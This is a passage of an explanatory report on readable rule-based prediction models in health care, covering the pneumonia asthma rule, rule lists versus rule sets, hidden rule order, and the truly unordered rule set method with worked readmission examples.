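# Rule-based models that experts can read and edit in health care and other high-stakes work

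## What is a rule-based model, and why might a clinician want to change one?

A rule-based model makes predictions using if-then statements, such as "if the patient is 75 or older, the risk of readmission is 10%". People can write these rules by hand, as they have long done in medicine, or an algorithm can extract them from the records of past patients. Wang and Rudin (2015) point out in *Falling Rule Lists* that medical experts, not algorithms, designed most of the models now used for medical decisions. A doctor with no training in statistics can read a single rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with a neural network because it stores what it has learned in hundreds or millions of numeric weights. How useful the objection is depends on whether the doctor can then correct the rule, and on how the rules fit together.

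### Conditions, coverage and the default rule

A rule has a condition and a prediction. The condition is one or more tests on a patient's recorded features, and the patient must pass all of them: "urea is high and breathing is fast". The prediction is either a class, such as "high risk", or a probability. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, estimate the probability by counting:

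risk = (patients who meet the condition and had the outcome) ÷ (all patients who meet the condition)

A rule's coverage is the set of patients in the data who meet its condition. Suppose 500 patients in a hospital's records are 75 or older, and 50 of them came back within a month. The rule "if age is 75 or more" then covers 500 patients and predicts a 10% risk of coming back within a month. At another hospital, the rule would have the same condition but cover different patients, so the 10% might well be wrong.

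Now add a rule about urea and breathing, again with invented numbers. Printed with "else if" between them, the rules form a rule list:

```
IF urea is high AND breathing is fast    THEN risk is 22%
ELSE IF age is 75 or more                THEN risk is 10%
ELSE                                     risk is 4%
```

Printed without it, they form a rule set:

```
IF urea is high AND breathing is fast    THEN risk is 22%
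IF age is 75 or more                     THEN risk is 10%
If no rule applies                       risk is 4%
```

The last line in each version is the default rule, which many papers call the else rule. It gives the prediction for anyone no other rule covers, such as a 40-year-old with normal urea and normal breathing. An 80-year-old with high urea and fast breathing meets both conditions, which researchers call overlap. In the list, the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies, so this patient's risk is 22%. The rules in the set have no order, so the set needs another convention to decide which prediction to use.

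Real models are similar but longer. Wang and Rudin's program used the records of 961 patients to learn a seven-line list for judging whether a breast mass is malignant. The top line covers 230 patients aged 60 or over with an irregularly shaped mass and gives them a risk of 85%. The default rule at the bottom covers 366 patients, more than a third of the total, and gives them a risk of 10%.

### Where the rules come from

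A program that learns rules from data searches for conditions, scores each candidate rule and limits how many it keeps. RL (short for Rule Learner), a program from the University of Pittsburgh, begins with broad conditions and makes them more specific. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives its scoring formula for a yes-or-no outcome: (correct predictions + 1) ÷ (all predictions + 2). A rule that is right for 47 of the 48 patients it covers scores 0.96. One that is right for both of its two patients scores only 0.75, because two patients are weak evidence. RL kept a rule if its score passed a threshold and it covered enough patients, including at least one whom no earlier rule covered. These limits left 35 rules in the 2005 study. An earlier version of the system, described in *An evaluation of machine-learning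 methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), kept far more. It started from 738 candidate rules, and a second program cut them down to sets of between 90 and 427. Yang and van Leeuwen note that finding even the single best yes-or-no rule is NP-hard. Learners therefore take shortcuts instead of checking every possible combination, and they find a good set of rules rather than the best one.

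### The asthma rule

The standard example of a rule that needed changing comes from this Pittsburgh work. In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and mildly ill patients are more comfortable at home. The group had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. They used 9,847 records to train several kinds of models and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

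*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule-based model that predicts whether a patient is at low or high risk of dying. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Another predicted high risk if systolic blood pressure was below 60. If no rule applied, the model predicted high risk, because wrongly calling a patient high-risk was the less serious mistake. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die, and the team could meet that limit by raising the penalty for wrongly calling a patient low-risk. One version labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

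On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the rule learner also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) made the episode famous. The rule looked absurd because asthma is a serious danger to someone with pneumonia. But the project's doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, as Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

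The 1995 and 1997 papers print other rules but not the asthma rule, so the story depends on Caruana, who worked on the project and wrote his account about two decades later. The part about intensive care seems to be the doctors' reasoning at a meeting, not something anyone measured. The pattern itself is better supported, because when Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of model to the data on the 14,199 patients, it too assigned a lower risk to people with asthma.

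The rule was correct for hospital patients, but it was dangerous because the group planned to use it to help decide who could be treated at home. Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they explained in 1997, that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, who did well because of the treatment they received in hospital. A model that called them low-risk would have given doctors a reason to withhold that treatment. Better data would have been hard to get, since nobody could ethically send severely ill patients home at random to see what happened.

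Caruana adds that the same rule would be fine for an insurer. A company estimating how much money to set aside for future care should use the death rates that actually occur with treatment. So nobody can judge whether a rule is sound without knowing what decision it will inform, even if they have the data.

### Why the test scores gave no warning

The usual score for models of this kind is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for raising an alarm moves. For a model that predicts death, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The score depends only on how the model ranks patients, as Cooper and colleagues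 stress in their 2005 paper, so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it.

On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted risk factors. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the neural network scored only about 0.02 higher. Nobody could have detected the asthma problem from these scores, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. A model that ranked people with asthma as safer was therefore ranking them correctly, which raised its score.

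The team discovered the problem because someone could read the rule. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network surely had too. They could have repaired the network for asthma in several ways, such as retraining it without those patients, but they dropped it because they couldn't find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. Caruana and colleagues report that the project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

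The readable rules exposed the asthma pattern but left at least one other suspicious pattern hidden. The newer model in the 2015 paper is a generalized additive model, which adds up one risk curve per feature plus a few for pairs of features, so a person can inspect each curve. It scored 0.857 on the pneumonia data, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and his coauthors suspect the same cause as with asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because, according to Caruana, the old rule learner had produced no rule about it. The 1997 rule sets also averaged 204 rules, which is a lot for a busy doctor to check.

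### Reading, predicting, judging and changing

The asthma story involves several separate abilities, and a person can have one without the others. People often call a model like this "interpretable" without distinguishing between them.

Reading a rule means understanding what it claims and about whom. Anyone at the project meeting could do that with the asthma rule.

Predicting the model's output for a given patient is harder, because several rules may apply at once. The Pittsburgh system settled conflicts by adding up the strengths of the rules on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. Two rules with strengths of 0.95 and 0.90 that predict death would narrowly outvote three rules of 0.60 that predict survival. Someone who understood the asthma rule would still have to find all the other rules that covered a particular patient with asthma to know what the model would predict.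 Researchers test this ability with forward simulation, in which a person is given a model and a case and has to work out the model's answer. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, asked people to do this for imaginary aliens with imaginary illnesses, so that medical knowledge would not help. This is a sensible way to isolate the skill, but it also means that a high score is no evidence that the person would have spotted the asthma rule.

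Judging whether a rule is medically sound takes medical knowledge, which Lage and colleagues kept out of their study. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) examined this step by itself. It learned 126 rules for predicting deaths in intensive care, then asked 15 clinicians at the University of California San Francisco how risky each rule's group of patients was compared with the general population, without showing them the actual death rates. On average, the groups that the clinicians ranked as riskier did have higher death rates. That is encouraging, but agreeing with the data isn't quite the same as being medically sound. A clinician who rated pneumonia patients with asthma as high-risk would have disagreed with the Pittsburgh data but would have been right for the purpose of deciding whom to admit.

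An expert who finds a dangerous rule can remove it or add a rule that corrects it. Caruana and colleagues note that dangerous rules were easy to recognize and remove. Removing the asthma rule, though, only takes away one reason for predicting low risk. A 20-year-old with asthma and adequate blood oxygen would still meet the condition of the rule for patients under 23, which counts towards "low risk". An expert who wants asthma to raise the predicted risk has to write a new rule. In the logistic regression, the equivalent choice was between setting the asthma weight to zero and making it positive. Caruana later argued against deleting such variables from the data, and recommended keeping them in a model that people can read and then editing what the model learned about them.

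An expert can also influence a model without editing its rules. In human-in-the-loop learning, people contribute judgments or corrections that an algorithm takes into account as it builds a model. The 15 clinicians in San Francisco, for example, rated groups of patients, and the researchers turned the ratings into prior assumptions for the learning algorithm to use alongside the data.

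## Why does the order of the rules matter to the reader?

To check a rule, an expert has to know which patients it applies to. A rule in a rule list applies only to patients who meet its condition and none of the conditions above it. In *Rule Induction with CN2* (1991), Clark and Boswell gave the example of a list that begins "if it has feathers, it is a bird" and continues "else if it has two legs, it is a human". Read alone, the second rule is wrong, because birds have two legs too. It works only for things without feathers. Clark and Boswell considered this dependence on earlier rules a significant disadvantage, because experts usually have to validate learned rules before anyone uses them, and it is hard to work out what a rule far down a long list means.

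Each rule in a list depends on the rules before it because of how programs learn lists. CN2, the program in Clark and Boswell's paper, finds a good rule, adds it to the end of the list and deletes every example the rule covers. It then learns the next rule from the examples that remain. Clark and Boswell also wrote a version that learns unordered rules. After finding a rule for birds, that version deletes only the birds the rule covers, so each rule is tested against all the examples of other classes.

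### Two rules and 1,000 patients

The order of the rules can change the numbers a lot. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 88 of whom came back within a month. Rule A covers patients with high urea, and rule B covers patients aged 75 or more.

| Group | Patients | Came back | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urea only (A) | 150 | 36 | 24% |
| High urea and 75 or older (A and B) | 50 | 24 | 48% |
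| 75 or older only (B) | 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 550 | 22 | 4% |

Rule A covers 200 patients in total, and 60 of them came back, so its rate is 30%. Rule B covers 300, and 30 came back, which is 10%. Now put them in a list with A first:

```
IF urea is high               THEN risk is 30%
ELSE IF age is 75 or more     THEN risk is 2.4%
ELSE                          risk is 4%
```

The second line applies only to the 250 older patients whose urea is normal, and 2.4% is the correct rate for them. But a clinician who reads it alone will think that old age lowers the risk, since 2.4% is below even the default. The line looks as absurd as the asthma rule, although nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Of the 30 older patients who were readmitted, 24 had high urea, and the first line already covers them. If the clinician tried to correct the second line by raising it to 10%, the list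 would predict 25 readmissions in a group that had 6.

With B first, the list would give a risk of 10% for older patients, 24% for younger patients with high urea and 4% for everyone else. The 50 patients who meet both conditions get a risk of 10% from this list and 30% from the other, but their actual rate is 48%. To predict their risk correctly, someone would have to add a third rule for patients who meet both conditions and put it at the top.

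The same thing happens in real models. Wang and Rudin learned a list for predicting readmission from the records of 7,944 patients at an American hospital. Its seventh line gives a 6% risk to patients who have missed appointments. The overall rate in the data works out at about 9.5%, so missing appointments looks slightly protective. However, the first, third and fifth lines have already taken out the patients who missed appointments and also had bed sores, were frail or neglected, or had suicidal or violent thoughts. If we put those patients back, the group grows from 1,127 to 2,525 and its readmission rate is about 18%, nearly twice the average. (The figure for everyone who missed appointments may differ a little, because the second and sixth lines could include some of them too.)

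### Counting the conditions a reader has to check

In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed a way to measure this burden. They count a rule's own conditions and add the conditions of all the rules before it:

effective length of rule *i* = conditions in rule 1 + conditions in rule 2 + … + conditions in rule *i*

One example list for diagnosing diseases has six rules and a default. The third rule predicts diabetes for patients who are 60 or older and have a BMI above a certain level. It has only two printed conditions, but it applies only if the two earlier rules don't, so the patient must also not be a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and must not be at risk of depression. Counting the conditions in those earlier rules gives an effective length of six. Across the whole list, rules average 1.7 printed conditions and an effective length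 of 6.7. The rule set learned from the same data has seven rules, with an average of 2.6 conditions each. The list looks simpler on the page, but by this measure it is much harder to read.

A longer list also gives the reader more conditions to check per rule, on average. If each of *K* rules has *m* conditions, the average effective length is *m*(*K* + 1)/2, so ten rules with two conditions each have an average effective length of 11. On a dataset of about 150,000 patients with one of six diseases, Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average of 8.5 for a list of 11 rules and 3.2 for their own set of 12 rules.

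This measure is rough. It counts all the conditions in a failed rule, though one failed condition is enough to rule it out for a particular patient. But the count understates the difficulty of understanding the rule in general, because a patient can fail a three-condition rule in several ways. The measure also favours rule sets because it adds nothing for the other rules in a set, which is fair only if those rules really have no effect.

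### Hidden order

Order often matters even when the rules are printed as a set. Suppose the hospital prints the two rules with 30% for high urea and 10% for age 75 or more, and no "else". Fifty patients still meet both conditions, and the program has to give them a prediction. Many programs rank the rules by how well each did on the training data and use the highest-ranked one that applies. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most rule sets described as unordered are therefore not truly unordered. They list several that rank rules by accuracy, F1 score or a statistical test. This report calls such a ranking a hidden order.

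The F1 score combines how often a rule is right with how many of the relevant cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions ÷ (cases the rule covers + all cases with the predicted outcome)

If both rules predict readmission, A scores 2 × 60 ÷ (200 + 88) = 0.42 and B scores 2 × 30 ÷ (300 + 88) = 0.15. The rule set therefore uses A for the 50 patients in the overlap and B only for the 250 older patients with normal urea. It still shows B's risk as 10%, which is right across all 300 older patients but about four times too high for those 250. The rule list gave their risk as 2.4%.

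The ranking can reverse if the rules predict a class instead of a probability, as many rule sets do. Suppose that A predicts "will come back" and B predicts "will not come back". B is now right for 270 of its 300 patients, and its F1 score is 2 × 270 ÷ (300 + 912) = 0.45, which beats A's 0.42. The rule set then predicts "will not come back" for all 50 patients with both conditions, even though nearly half of them did come back. To foresee this, a reader would need to know the ranking method, the scores and which rules overlap. Yang and van Leeuwen point out that this makes a hidden order harder to trace than the order of a list, which the reader can see.

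Some older programs, such as RIPPER and C4.5Rules, order their rules only partly. They learn a group of rules for each class and rank the classes. The rules within a group have no order, but a rule for a lower-ranked class applies only if no rule for a higher-ranked class applies.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, checked how often rules conflict in rule sets from two software packages. In those from Orange, a common machine-learning toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. In those from Boomer, which deliberately combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy, 99% could. These percentages count pairs of rules that could overlap for some possible case, not patients who meet both, so they don't measure how many predictions depend on the ranking. High percentages are to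 be expected because two rules can exclude each other only if they test the same feature and require different values, and short rules often test different features, such as urea and age.

Siala and colleagues also show that if a rule applies to a patient and no rule with a different prediction overlaps with it, the rule's printed condition is enough to explain the prediction. Without that guarantee, the reader has to consider the other rules too. For rule lists, finding a minimal explanation is NP-hard, so in general a person can't be expected to do it by hand.

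### How Interpretable Decision Sets limits overlap

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their learning algorithm to keep overlap low. It first finds combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the cases, and pairs each combination with each class to make candidate rules. It then looks for the set of rules with the highest weighted total of seven scores, which reward:

1. having few rules
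2. having few conditions
3. little overlap between rules that predict the same class
4. little overlap between rules that predict different classes
5. having at least one rule for every class
6. few cases covered by a rule that gets them wrong
7. many cases covered by at least one rule that gets them right

The penalty for overlap is the number of cases that both rules in a pair cover. If A and B predicted different classes, including both in the set would lower the fourth score by 50 points before weighting. The researchers chose the weights by testing different values on 5% of the data, and accepted only models with at most 15 rules and an average overlap of at most 10% per pair.

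The algorithm adds and removes rules step by step, which does not always produce the best set. The researchers prove that its expected score is at least about two-fifths of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a set with no rules would also meet it unless two of the seven scores had very large weights. The other five scores start at a maximum and fall as the set gets longer, overlaps more or makes more mistakes, so an empty set gets the maximum on all five.

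The experiments are better evidence that the penalty works. On the medical data, removing the two overlap terms raised the average overlap from 9% to 16% but barely changed the ROC-AUC (0.612 with the terms, 0.610 without). Removing the two brevity terms instead doubled the length of the rules, but it cut overlap to 4% and raised the ROC-AUC to 0.636. This makes sense because a short rule usually covers more patients and so has more chances to overlap with others, which means a designer who wants short rules will tend to get more conflicts between them.

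When rules still overlap, the algorithm uses the one with the highest F1 score by default, although users can choose another method, such as a majority vote. For patients whom no rule covers, it predicts the most common class. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that between 14% and 22% of cases needed either the tie-break or this default class, depending on the dataset. On the medical data, 13% of patients met no rule, which would leave at most 9% for the tie-break. This is hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 9% per pair of rules, because twelve rules form 66 pairs, which comes to about six overlapping pairs per patient. Both can be true only if the overlaps are concentrated in a small group of patients, or if the researchers did not count overlaps between rules for the same disease.

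Interpretable Decision Sets reduces conflicts between rules but resolves the remaining ones with a hidden order. Yang and van Leeuwen's truly unordered rule sets instead make a joint prediction where rules overlap.

### Rules for one class only

Another way to avoid conflict is to write rules for only one class and assign patients who match no rule to the other. If every rule predicts "will come back", a patient who matches several rules gets the same prediction from each, so the rules need no order.

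The drawback is that very different patients get the same prediction. A set that flags anyone who has high urea or is 75 or older would flag 450 of the 1,000 patients, 66 of whom came back. It would flag the group with a 48% rate and the group with a 2.4% rate in the same way. Yang and van Leeuwen note that methods of this kind typically give no probabilities, and that many also require numeric features such as age to be split into categories first.

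Negative predictions are harder to explain too. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* that the explanation for a patient who gets no flag is that no rule applied. A single fact, such as being 40, might rule out several rules, but the reader still has to check them all. It therefore matters which class the rules describe. If doctors want to decide who can safely go home, it would be better to write rules for the low-risk patients, so that nobody is sent home only because no rule applied to them.

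### The case for lists

Lists have an advantage when someone needs a prediction for one patient, because only one rule determines it and the reader can ignore every rule below that one. Clark and Boswell acknowledge that lists need no extra method for settling conflicts between rules. Their unordered rule sets were 2 percentage points more accurate than their lists on average over 12 datasets, but about twice as large.

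Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, compared lists and sets on 71 public datasets, using a measure that is fairer to lists than effective length. For a list, they count the conditions down to the rule that decides, plus one for the prediction. For a set, they count the rule that applies, add more if rules disagree, and count the whole set if no rule applies. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, the average explanation size was 3.3 for sets and 7.0 for lists. Among models that gave up some accuracy to be shorter, lists had the shorter explanations, averaging 2.1 compared with 3.4 for sets, at similar accuracy.

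The second result favors lists less than it seems to, because those lists were so short that they had practically no order to keep track of. Their average total size was 2.4, while even a list with one single-condition rule and a default has a size of 3.

Falling rule lists are a stronger argument. This is the name Wang and Rudin give to lists in which the risk goes down from each line to the next, like their lists for breast masses and readmission. Their algorithm enforces this by setting the odds on each line to the odds on the line below, multiplied by a factor of at least one. It could not produce the misleading list with A first, where the risk goes from 2.4% up to 4%. It could produce this one:

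```
IF urea is high AND age is 75 or more    THEN risk is 48%
ELSE IF urea is high                     THEN risk is 24%
ELSE                                     risk is 3.5%
```

A falling list sorts patients in the order a doctor might want to see them, so a doctor who only cares about the highest-risk patients can stop reading after a few lines. In the readmission list, the top three lines cover 17% of the patients and about 56% of those who came back. The lines that matter most to this doctor are also the easiest to read, because the top line has no earlier rules to take into account and the next few have only a handful of conditions above them. The sorting helps much less when a clinician wants to check the line about missed appointments, six rules further down.

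The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly on the readmission data. The falling lists had an average ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. On each of four public datasets, their ROC-AUC was 0.03 to 0.06 lower than that of logistic regression.

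## Can overlapping rules be combined without ranking them?

When rules overlap, a program can let every rule that applies contribute to the prediction without ranking them. Some older systems did this by adding up votes or counts. In Yang and van Leeuwen's truly unordered rule set (TURS), a patient who meets the conditions of several rules gets the outcome rate among all patients who meet the conditions of at least one of those rules.

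### How TURS makes a prediction

If only one rule applies, the patient gets that rule's risk. The program estimates this risk from everyone the rule covers, including patients whom other rules also cover. If several rules apply, the program merges their coverages into one group, counting each patient once, and uses the rate in that group. The merged group is the union of the coverages. If no rule applies, the default rule gives the rate among the remaining patients. The first two cases share a formula:

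risk = (patients with the outcome whom at least one applicable rule covers) ÷ (all patients whom at least one applicable rule covers)

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, rule A (high urea) and rule B (75 or older) both cover 50 patients, 24 of whom were readmitted. At least one of the rules covers 200 + 300 − 50 = 450 patients, of whom 60 + 30 − 24 = 66 were readmitted, a rate of 14.7%.

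| Group | Patients behind the estimate | TURS risk | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urea only | 200 (A) | 30% | 24% |
| High urea and 75 or older | 450 (A or B) | 14.7% | 48% |
| 75 or older only | 300 (B) | 10% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 550 (default) | 4% | 4% |

The two rules have no hidden order, so swapping them on the page would change nothing. A reader can also tell which patients rule A applies to without looking at rule B, which is why Yang and van Leeuwen call the rules self-standing. But the predictions are wrong for every group with a risk factor, and badly wrong for patients who have both. They add up to about 99 readmissions, although only 88 patients were readmitted.

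### Why the union and not the intersection?

Yang and van Leeuwen give four reasons against the obvious alternative, which is to predict 48% based only on the 50 patients who meet both conditions (the intersection).

Two of the reasons for using the union rather than the intersection are practical. Overlaps are often small, so rates estimated from them are unreliable. A new patient may also meet a combination of conditions that nobody in the data met, in which case the intersection is empty but the union still contains patients. If A and B had no patients in common, the union's rate would be the average of their rates weighted by coverage: (200 × 30% + 300 × 10%) ÷ 500 = 18%. The program only has to store how many patients with each outcome fell under each combination of rules, so it can make predictions without the original records.

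Yang and van Leeuwen's other reasons concern how people read the rules. They argue that giving the overlap its own rate treats those patients as a separate group, which makes the model equivalent to a rule list or a set with a hidden order. A's 30% also no longer applies to everyone who meets A's condition. This last argument seems weak, because using the union's rate has the same effect. The 50 patients in the overlap get 14.7%, and the model uses the 30% only for the 150 patients with high urea alone.

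The strength of the reliability argument depends on the size of the overlap. With 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 48% runs from about 34% to 62%, which is imprecise, but even the bottom of the range is more than twice 14.7%. There is also experimental evidence for using the intersection. In *Classification with Intersecting Rules*, Lindgren and Boström report that unordered rule sets became significantly more accurate when they calculated probabilities from the intersection instead of the union. Where the intersection was empty, they used as few intersecting regions as possible, so unseen combinations don't rule out the approach. Their result doesn't settle the question for TURS, though, because they studied overlapping rules that predict different classes, and Yang and van Leeuwen try to avoid learning such rules.

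### Two risk factors, lower risk

Under rules A and B, a patient with high urea has a predicted risk of 30% at age 74 and 14.7% at 75. Clinicians would expect the risk to be higher at 75, because risk factors usually compound. Many medical scores add points for each one.

The same problem arises whenever patients who meet both conditions are at higher risk than the average for either rule. The union consists of all of one rule's patients plus the other rule's remaining patients, who have a lower rate than their own rule shows. The union's rate therefore cannot exceed the higher of the two printed risks, and it can be lower than both. Suppose two rules each cover 200 patients with a 20% risk, and 20 of the 50 patients they share were readmitted. The union then has 350 patients and 60 readmissions, so the model would predict a 17% risk for the shared patients, whose actual rate is 40%.

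Yang and van Leeuwen's introductory example has the same structure. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, another gives evening departures from large hubs 35%, and the default is 15%. A flight leaving a large hub on a snowy winter evening meets the conditions of both rules. Even if snow and evening traffic make each other worse, the model can't give that flight more than a 72% chance of delay.

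They explain the union as a logical "or". When a case matches both rules, they treat it as ambiguous which rule describes it, and they use the larger, more mixed group to reflect that ambiguity. This is coherent as probability, since 14.7% is the rate among patients who have high urea or are 75 or older. But a clinician with a 75-year-old patient whose urea is high knows that both conditions hold, and wants the risk for someone with both.

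### The reply: A and B should not end up in the same model

The best defence of TURS is that its learning algorithm should avoid pairs of rules like A and B. Yang and van Leeuwen want overlap consistency, meaning that overlapping rules should predict similar risks. If A predicted 21% and B predicted 20%, either rule would usually be a fair explanation of the joint prediction.

They prove that inconsistency is penalized. Their first theorem compares TURS with an ideal model that knows the true rate in each of three groups: patients who meet only A's condition, only B's, or both.

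extra loss = share in A only × D(rate in A only, risk of rule A)
 + share in B only × D(rate in B only, risk of rule B)
 + share in both × D(rate in both, rate in the union)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits per patient needed to record the outcomes using a prediction instead of the true rate. It is zero if the prediction equals the true rate and positive otherwise. For the 1,000 patients, the three terms are 1.9, 16.2 and 22.5 bits, about 41 in total. More than half of the total comes from the 50 patients in the overlap. The loss is zero only if all three groups have the same rate.

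A second theorem guarantees a minimum loss when overlapping rules disagree, and this minimum grows with the size of the overlap and the gap between the rules. But the theorem assumes that patients in the overlap resemble those covered by one of the rules, which is false when risks compound strongly. For A and B, the minimum is zero. The defence therefore has to rely on the first theorem, which counts the difference between 48% and 14.7% as a loss.

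### What the learning algorithm would do with A and B

A loss only helps if the algorithm can find a better set of rules. TURS uses the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete record of the rules and the data:

total length = bits to write down the rules + bits to record the outcomes, given the predicted risks + a correction for estimating the risks from the same data

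Likely outcomes take fewer bits to record. If the predicted risk is 30%, recording a readmission takes 1.7 bits and recording its absence takes 0.5. Rules with more conditions take more bits to write down, so a new rule has to save more bits in recording outcomes than it takes to write. Nobody has to choose a weight for simplicity, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues chose a weight for each of their seven scores. The correction counts patients in an overlap once for each rule that covers them, which adds a small extra penalty for overlap.

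Recording the outcomes of the 1,000 patients takes about 430 bits with no rules and 351 with rule A. Adding rule B raises this to 384, even before counting the bits needed to write B down, so the reply is right that the algorithm would not add it.

The result is still not what a clinician would want. With these two features, the algorithm would probably stop after rule A and give everyone else a default risk of 3.5%. A patient with both risk factors would get 30%, which is better than 14.7% but well below 48%, and age would have no effect.

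To predict 48%, the model would need to split rule A into two rules that do not overlap:

```
IF urea is high AND age is 75 or more    THEN risk is 48%
IF urea is high AND age is under 75      THEN risk is 24%
If no rule applies                       risk is 3.5%
```

The split would save another 7 bits on the outcomes, but writing the age condition twice takes more than 12 bits if the algorithm chooses from 20 possible age limits, as in Yang and van Leeuwen's experiments. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the split would save about 71 bits, which would outweigh the added length. So the learning method can represent compounding risks, but it needs enough data to justify the extra rules, and hospitals have the least data on rare combinations of risk factors.

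Keeping A and B and adding a third rule that gives patients with both conditions a 48% risk would not solve this. Those patients would then meet all three rules, but the union would still be the same 450 people, so the prediction would stay at 14.7%. The first version of TURS, described in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2022), could have used the third rule because it treated a rule whose coverage lies entirely inside another's as an exception that replaces the broader rule. Yang and van Leeuwen later dropped exceptions to treat all overlaps the same way, and because learned models rarely contained any.

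That change made the model simpler but removed the most natural way to state a compound risk. The old version was not entirely transparent either, because whether one rule counted as an exception to another depended on which patients the rules covered in the data. A reader cannot always work that out from the printed conditions.

### How the algorithm searches for rules

The algorithm starts with no rules and adds one at a time until the total length stops falling. It chooses each rule by its learning speed, the number of bits it saves per newly covered patient. Rules that cover no new patients are not eligible.

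To build a rule, the algorithm adds conditions one at a time and keeps ten candidates at each step. It sorts the candidates by the share of patients the latest condition keeps (up to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on) and takes the best from each band, a method Yang and van Leeuwen call patience-diversified beam search. If it kept the ten with the highest learning speed instead, it would tend to pick conditions that exclude most patients straight away, which closes off many other rules. When they replaced the method with an ordinary search, ROC-AUC fell slightly overall, although two small datasets did better.

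The algorithm adds a condition to a rule only if a look-ahead test shows that the condition shortens the combined record of the patients who still meet the rule and those it excludes. Without this test, the algorithm could make a rule look good by leaving the difficult patients for later rules.

The test can spare experts from checking misleading rules. Yang and van Leeuwen simulated 100 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and 50 yes-or-no features, only one of which affected the outcome. With the test, the algorithm found a single rule with a single condition every time. Without it, the algorithm produced an average of 12 rules with between five and six conditions each, nearly all of them about irrelevant features. The average ROC-AUC was almost the same, at 0.724 with the test and 0.722 without, so an expert could not have detected the misleading rules from that score.

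Yang and van Leeuwen redesigned the search because the earlier version sometimes predicted poorly in a hospital study, *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues, 2025).

### How accurate and how short are the models?

Yang and van Leeuwen tested the current version of TURS on 31 public datasets, including some on diabetes, heart disease and mammography. They compared it with eight other programs that learn rules or decision trees. TURS had the highest ROC-AUC on 11 datasets, counting ties, and was never more than 0.07 behind the best program. It did at least as well as Interpretable Decision Sets on all 30 datasets for which that program finished within the time limit.

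The most useful comparison is with CLASSY, which also uses minimum description length but learns ordinary, ordered rule lists. TURS and CLASSY each had the higher ROC-AUC on 15 datasets, and they tied on one other. Giving up the order of the rules therefore did not consistently raise or lower ROC-AUC.

The models were also fairly short. Yang and van Leeuwen counted all the conditions in each model, ignoring competitors whose ROC-AUC was more than 0.1 below that of TURS. On this count, TURS had the smallest model, or tied for it, on 16 of the 31 datasets. On the diabetes data, which has 768 cases, the results were:

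| Program | ROC-AUC | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TURS | 0.748 | 3.4 | 6 |
| CLASSY (rule list) | 0.737 | 2.6 | 5 |
| CN2 (unordered) | 0.709 | 31.2 | 170 |

These are averages over five rounds of training and testing. An expert could read the TURS or CLASSY model in a minute, and with only two or three rules, the order of the list would hardly matter. On harder problems, TURS can produce models far larger than anyone would check by hand. Its model for a dataset with 12 classes had 156 rules and 687 conditions.

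The researchers also recalculated each rule's probabilities on the test data and measured how far they differed from the printed ones. The differences were smaller for TURS than for any other program except Interpretable Decision Sets, whose rules were so broad that they were stable but predicted poorly. This helps someone who has to judge a rule by its probability, because a printed 30% is more likely to mean about 30% for the next group of patients. However, this applies to patients from the same source as the training data, and the researchers did not test the rules at another hospital.

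### Do the overlapping rules agree?

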